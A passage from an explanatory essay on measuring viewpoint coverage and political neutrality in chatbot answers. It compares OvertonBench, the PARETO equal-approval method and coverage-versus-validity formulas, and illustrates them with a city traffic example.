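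The models' average score across all 60 questions, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.39, and individual models ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. If a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight models covered it, the score rises to 0.69. If the models' omissions were unrelated, eight answers that each had a 39% chance of covering a viewpoint would together cover about 98% of viewpoints (1 − 0.61⁸). Some viewpoints are harder to represent than others, but the gap suggests that someone who consults several chatbots will often find the same positions missing from all of them.

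However, a viewpoint can score low even when the text includes it. Suppose ten people share a view, and six rate an answer 5 while four rate it 2. Most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8, so the viewpoint counts as uncovered. This may help explain why seven of the eight models had weighted scores below 0.52, the score for an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, because people who hold the same view don't always agree about whether an answer expresses it.

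The groups can also be very small. On a question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four viewpoints and scored 0.25. Its weighted score was only 0.017, which means the viewpoint belonged to about one participant in 60. One person is hardly a substantial part of the population, so the viewpoint would not meet the definition of a reasonable answer unless there was also some evidence for it.

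As a check on the groups, the researchers report that participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some difference was inevitable because they had formed the groups from the same votes. The 49% approval rate is high enough to suggest that some of the groups differed only in detail.

### An automated version of the test

Asking 1,208 people about every new model is expensive, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each person's ratings on the political questions from what that person had written and how they had rated the other seven models. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, which seems high enough for the automated method to replace most human studies.

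But the researchers replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh but Gemini's predictions would rank first. A developer who used the automated score to choose between versions of a model could easily pick the wrong one. The researchers suggest using the score to narrow down candidates before a human study, but they also use it on its own to score three newer models, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

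### Whether coverage conflicts with perceived neutrality

Fifteen of the questions came from the study in which Americans rated the political slant of AI models, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare the two measures. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (correlation −0.41). This could be because a vague, centrist answer sounds neutral by leaving out most viewpoints, while an answer that states several views plainly gives readers more to object to.

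The comparison uses only seven models and those 15 questions. If the two measures were unrelated, a sample of seven models would still show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. One model, o4-mini, had the highest coverage on these questions and was also the second most slanted on the earlier study's leaderboard, so it may account for much of the pattern. The result is good evidence that low slant doesn't guarantee high coverage, but weak evidence that developers must give up one to get the other.

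### Maximum equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, based partly on research into conflict mediation. It argues that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, so an answer should please both sides as much as possible and to the same degree.

Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval that two sides give to answer *y* when someone asks question *x*. First, discard any answer if another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that remain make up the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). The maximum equal approval response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

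*y** = the *y* in *P*(*x*) that minimises |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|

The frontier matters because two sides can be equally unhappy with an answer. A refusal to answer might score 0.3 with both sides, but it would be worse than an answer that scored 0.6 with both.

To test the idea, the researchers built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 disputed American issues and adapted ten questions about each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. They collected eight kinds of response to every question, each with a target length of 150 words. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, two that argued for opposite sides and one that gave each side a paragraph of equal length. Each of 7,434 Americans stated their position on four issues and rated one response on each. The table shows the average approval for each kind of response, on a scale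 from 0 to 1, and how often that kind came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
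| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Pleasing both sides equally is not enough. Grok's default responses pleased the two sides almost equally on average, but they reached the frontier on only 5% of issues because other responses usually pleased both sides more.

Each side's approval was, on average, less than 10% lower for the balanced response than for a response that argued only for that side. This is encouraging for developers who worry that partisans will abandon a balanced chatbot. But the drop varied a lot by issue. It was 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. That is plausible, and one participant complained that there was no second side to school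 vouchers. But paragraphs of equal length can contain arguments of unequal quality, so the researchers can't rule out that some people found the case made for their own side weak.

The 60% also shows that the two-paragraph format works, not that GPT-5.4 is unusually neutral, because the researchers gave it the arguments for both sides and told it to balance them. They asked the five models only for an answer. "Best" means best of eight, since nobody can test every possible response.

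### Two sides from one survey question

The researchers chose PARETO's sides before anyone took part. For each issue, they searched old opinion polls for a common question that captured the main disagreement, and its two answers became the sides. For gun control, they compared three questions that pollsters had often asked and settled on a choice between stricter measures and broad Second Amendment rights. The same question produced six viewpoints in OvertonBench, including the mixed position, but people who held that position had to pick one of the two sides in PARETO.

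The abortion question loses detail in a similar way. Pollsters often offer four answers, from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases, but PARETO merged them into two. The conservative side's average therefore can't show whether the 26% drop came mainly from people who would ban every abortion or from people who would allow some.

GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced responses using the same two sides that the researchers used to sort the participants, so a third position could be missing from both the responses and the test.

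The traffic example shows how this can happen. Of the 100 residents in the earlier votes, 40 want to keep access to the centre, 35 want to close it to cars and 25 want a charge. Suppose a survey asks them to choose between keeping access and closure. The 25 supporters of a charge prefer closure to the present arrangements, so they join the "close" side, which now has 60 people. A chatbot then writes two answers. One presents only keeping access and closure, and the other also presents the charge. Suppose the residents' average approval is as follows:

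| Answer | Keep (40) | Close (35) | Charge (25) | "Keep" side | "Close" side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the charge | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| With the charge | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Neither answer has higher approval than the other on both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the answer without the charge wins because its approval is exactly equal on the two sides. The 25 people it ignores rate it low, but their ratings are averaged into the "close" side and don't show up separately. If the survey had offered three choices, the gap between the happiest and unhappiest groups would be 0.24 without the charge and 0.14 with it, so the answer with the charge would win, even though the residents and their ratings are the same.

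Stray and colleagues avoid the common simplification of sorting everybody into liberals and conservatives. They found that the main pattern in participants' positions on the 20 issues was the liberal-conservative spectrum, but a second, unrelated pattern explained almost as much of the variation. Views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the liberal-conservative spectrum, and most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Each person answered only four issue questions, so these patterns are rough estimates. They support defining sides separately for each issue, but they don't show that two sides are enough for any issue.

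The researchers acknowledge that an issue may have more than two major positions and that people may dispute which ones count. They propose finding the sides by proportional clustering. Like the methods for building proportional slates, it guarantees a place to any group with similar views that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. This rule would replace the researchers' own judgement about what the two sides are. Their definition of equal approval can be extended to more than two sides.

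Somebody would still have to choose *k*. With three sides, the 25 supporters of a charge could still be left out, because they make up less than a third of the residents.

### Coverage and validity

A chatbot could improve its coverage by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore pairs coverage with a second measure, validity. If *H* is the set of positions that people in the reference population support or consider defensible, and *A* is the set of positions in the answer, then

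*coverage* = |*A* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

*validity* = |*A* ∩ *H*| / |*A*|

The symbol ∩ means the positions that appear in both sets. Suppose a survey finds four positions on traffic: keep access, charge drivers, close the centre, and improve the buses first. A chatbot lists the first three and adds a monthly lottery for driving permits, a tunnel under the centre, and a ban on red cars. Its coverage is 3/4, because it left out improving the buses, and its validity is 3/6, because nobody in the survey wanted the three it added. If it had listed only keeping access and closing the centre, its validity would be 2/2 and its coverage 2/4.

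OvertonBench measures coverage but not validity. Participants rate whether an answer represents their view, so the ratings don't show whether it also includes a view nobody holds. Testers could check for this by asking participants whether they know of anyone who holds each position in the answer, though a small sample might miss a rare position.

Low validity is not always a fault. When Climate Assembly UK or a city adviser looks for options, a position that nobody yet holds may be what they need, and tradable permits presumably began as one. But it is a problem if an answer presents such an idea as something people already want. An adviser can avoid this by saying which positions have supporters and which are new suggestions.

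Clones can distort both measures. If *H* contains two versions of one position, an answer that mentions only one loses coverage. If *A* contains both, a repetitive answer looks richer than it is. The survey recommends removing duplicates and checking automated judges against human ones, especially for viewpoints the automated judges may have little information about.

### How the reference population changes the score

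Both formulas depend on *H*, which depends on whom the testers ask. Consider an answer that presents keeping access, a charge and closure. If *H* contains only the positions that the city's parties support, and these are the same three, the answer's coverage is 1. If *H* comes from the survey of residents, which also found support for putting buses first, its coverage is 0.75. If *H* comes from the residents of Canal Street, who want a limit on traffic in their own street before anything else, its coverage is 0. Each score is correct for its population, but readers can learn very little from a score if the developer doesn't name the population.

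OvertonBench reflects American opinion because only people in the United States rated the answers, although three quarters of its questions came from a dataset with contributors from many countries. A model could do well on a question about whether children should look after their elderly parents and still leave out a view that is common in India or Nigeria.

An average over a whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. Suppose, adapting an example from the survey, that a city is half drivers and half non-drivers, and that 80% of drivers and 20% of non-drivers want to keep access. A chatbot that reversed the two figures would misrepresent both groups but still report correctly that half the city wants to keep access. Breaking the results down by group would reveal the error, but only if each group has enough people in it. OvertonBench has about 60 people per question,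 too few to show much about the views of, for example, retired people who live in the countryside.

Researchers have hardly begun to measure coverage for particular groups. The survey examined 70 works on pluralism in AI and found four that had suitable human evidence and aimed to cover a range of viewpoints. All four used a whole population as the reference, and none measured whether an answer covered the range of views within a country compared with others, or within a subgroup. The survey's search rules may have missed some work.

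### What each measure rewards

Coverage favours long answers because its formula has no penalty for length. Adding another viewpoint can raise a model's score but never lower it, provided that the answer still represents the others well. Stray and colleagues criticise this because readers may dislike a long answer and some people approve of an answer less when it includes their opponents' views. Their own study held length roughly constant, which was sensible for comparing responses but did not test how an answer should handle many sides. If the opening and closing of a 150-word answer take 50 words, two sides would get 50 words each and six would get about 17.

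Equal approval is more likely to favour bland answers. If a strong argument for closure annoys opponents more than it pleases supporters, a model can raise its score by weakening the argument. Stray and colleagues expect people to give lower ratings to answers that argue weakly for their own side, which would discourage this. Their participants' feedback gives some support to both possibilities. People who liked a balanced response praised its clarity less often than people who liked a default one (72% against 82%). But 4% of ratings of balanced responses were strongly negative, compared with 7% for defaults, so most people did not seem to find the balanced responses empty.

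A vague answer may do well on coverage too, because OvertonBench records whether people *feel* represented. A resident who wants better buses might give a 4 to an answer like "some people have concerns about public transport", even though nobody else could tell from it what she wants. Researchers could test this by asking participants to mark the sentence that states their view, then asking other people what that sentence proposes.

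PARETO gives another reason for caution about such ratings. Participants rated how far they agreed that a response included their view, was fair and deserved their approval, and these ratings were closely related. On average, their fairness ratings for responses that argued only for their own side were within 2% of those for balanced responses. People seem to judge a response largely by whether they like it, and those who like it may not notice that another position is missing. It is therefore even more important to ask the people whose position might be missing, and to report their ratings separately.

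Neither measure directly rewards truth. In OvertonBench, residents who wrongly believe that the closure trial increased traffic could form their own group, and a model would gain coverage by making them feel represented. Under equal approval, a model might score higher by being evasive about the traffic counts. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value partly for this reason. They suspect that approval from opposing sides will push models towards accuracy, because each side will object to the other's misleading claims, but they have not tested this.

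### Scoring well by choosing the reference set

A developer who picks the reference set can raise a model's score without changing its answers. An answer that presents only keeping access and closure has a coverage of 1/3 if the set has six positions, 1/2 if it has four, and 1 if it has two. The developer can shrink the set less visibly than by deleting positions, either by merging the charge, the permits and the closure into "restrict cars" or by using a clustering method that produces fewer groups.

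The choice of questions also affects which model ranks as most pluralistic, so two companies could each truthfully advertise the top model by citing different questions. DeepSeek V3 had the highest coverage of the eight models on OvertonBench's 45 everyday questions and the lowest on its 15 political ones, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the everyday ones.

Training a model on a coverage score makes the reference set even more important. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, using a dataset of everyday situations, each with a list of machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. They removed duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until each situation had at least five. They then rewarded the model for matching more of the listed perspectives, not repeating itself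 and using the right format.

On the researchers' test set, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 27.2 when explicitly asked for several perspectives and 46.7 without being asked after training with this method. But the test set came from the same refined data as the training set, so much of the gain could reflect a closer match to the perspectives in that dataset. The researchers also report good results on OvertonBench, and these are more persuasive because the benchmark's viewpoints came from people's votes.

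The reward that Fu and colleagues use has no term for validity. An invented perspective doesn't reduce the share of the list that a model matches, and it can even raise the reward for variety. If four of a model's five perspectives are distinct, the distinct share is 0.80, and adding an invented perspective that differs from the others raises it to 0.83. Nothing suggests that Fu and colleagues chose their list to make their model score well, but a company could use the same method with a list that suited it.

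The simplest protection is to have someone other than the developer draw up the reference set and keep part of it out of training. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* also recommends that researchers report whose views they used, how they sampled those people and collected the candidate viewpoints, and how many people were in each subgroup. If a city required the company that supplied its traffic chatbot to report this, residents could see that a perfect score came from a list of two positions, and people on Canal Street could ask why nobody had sought their views.
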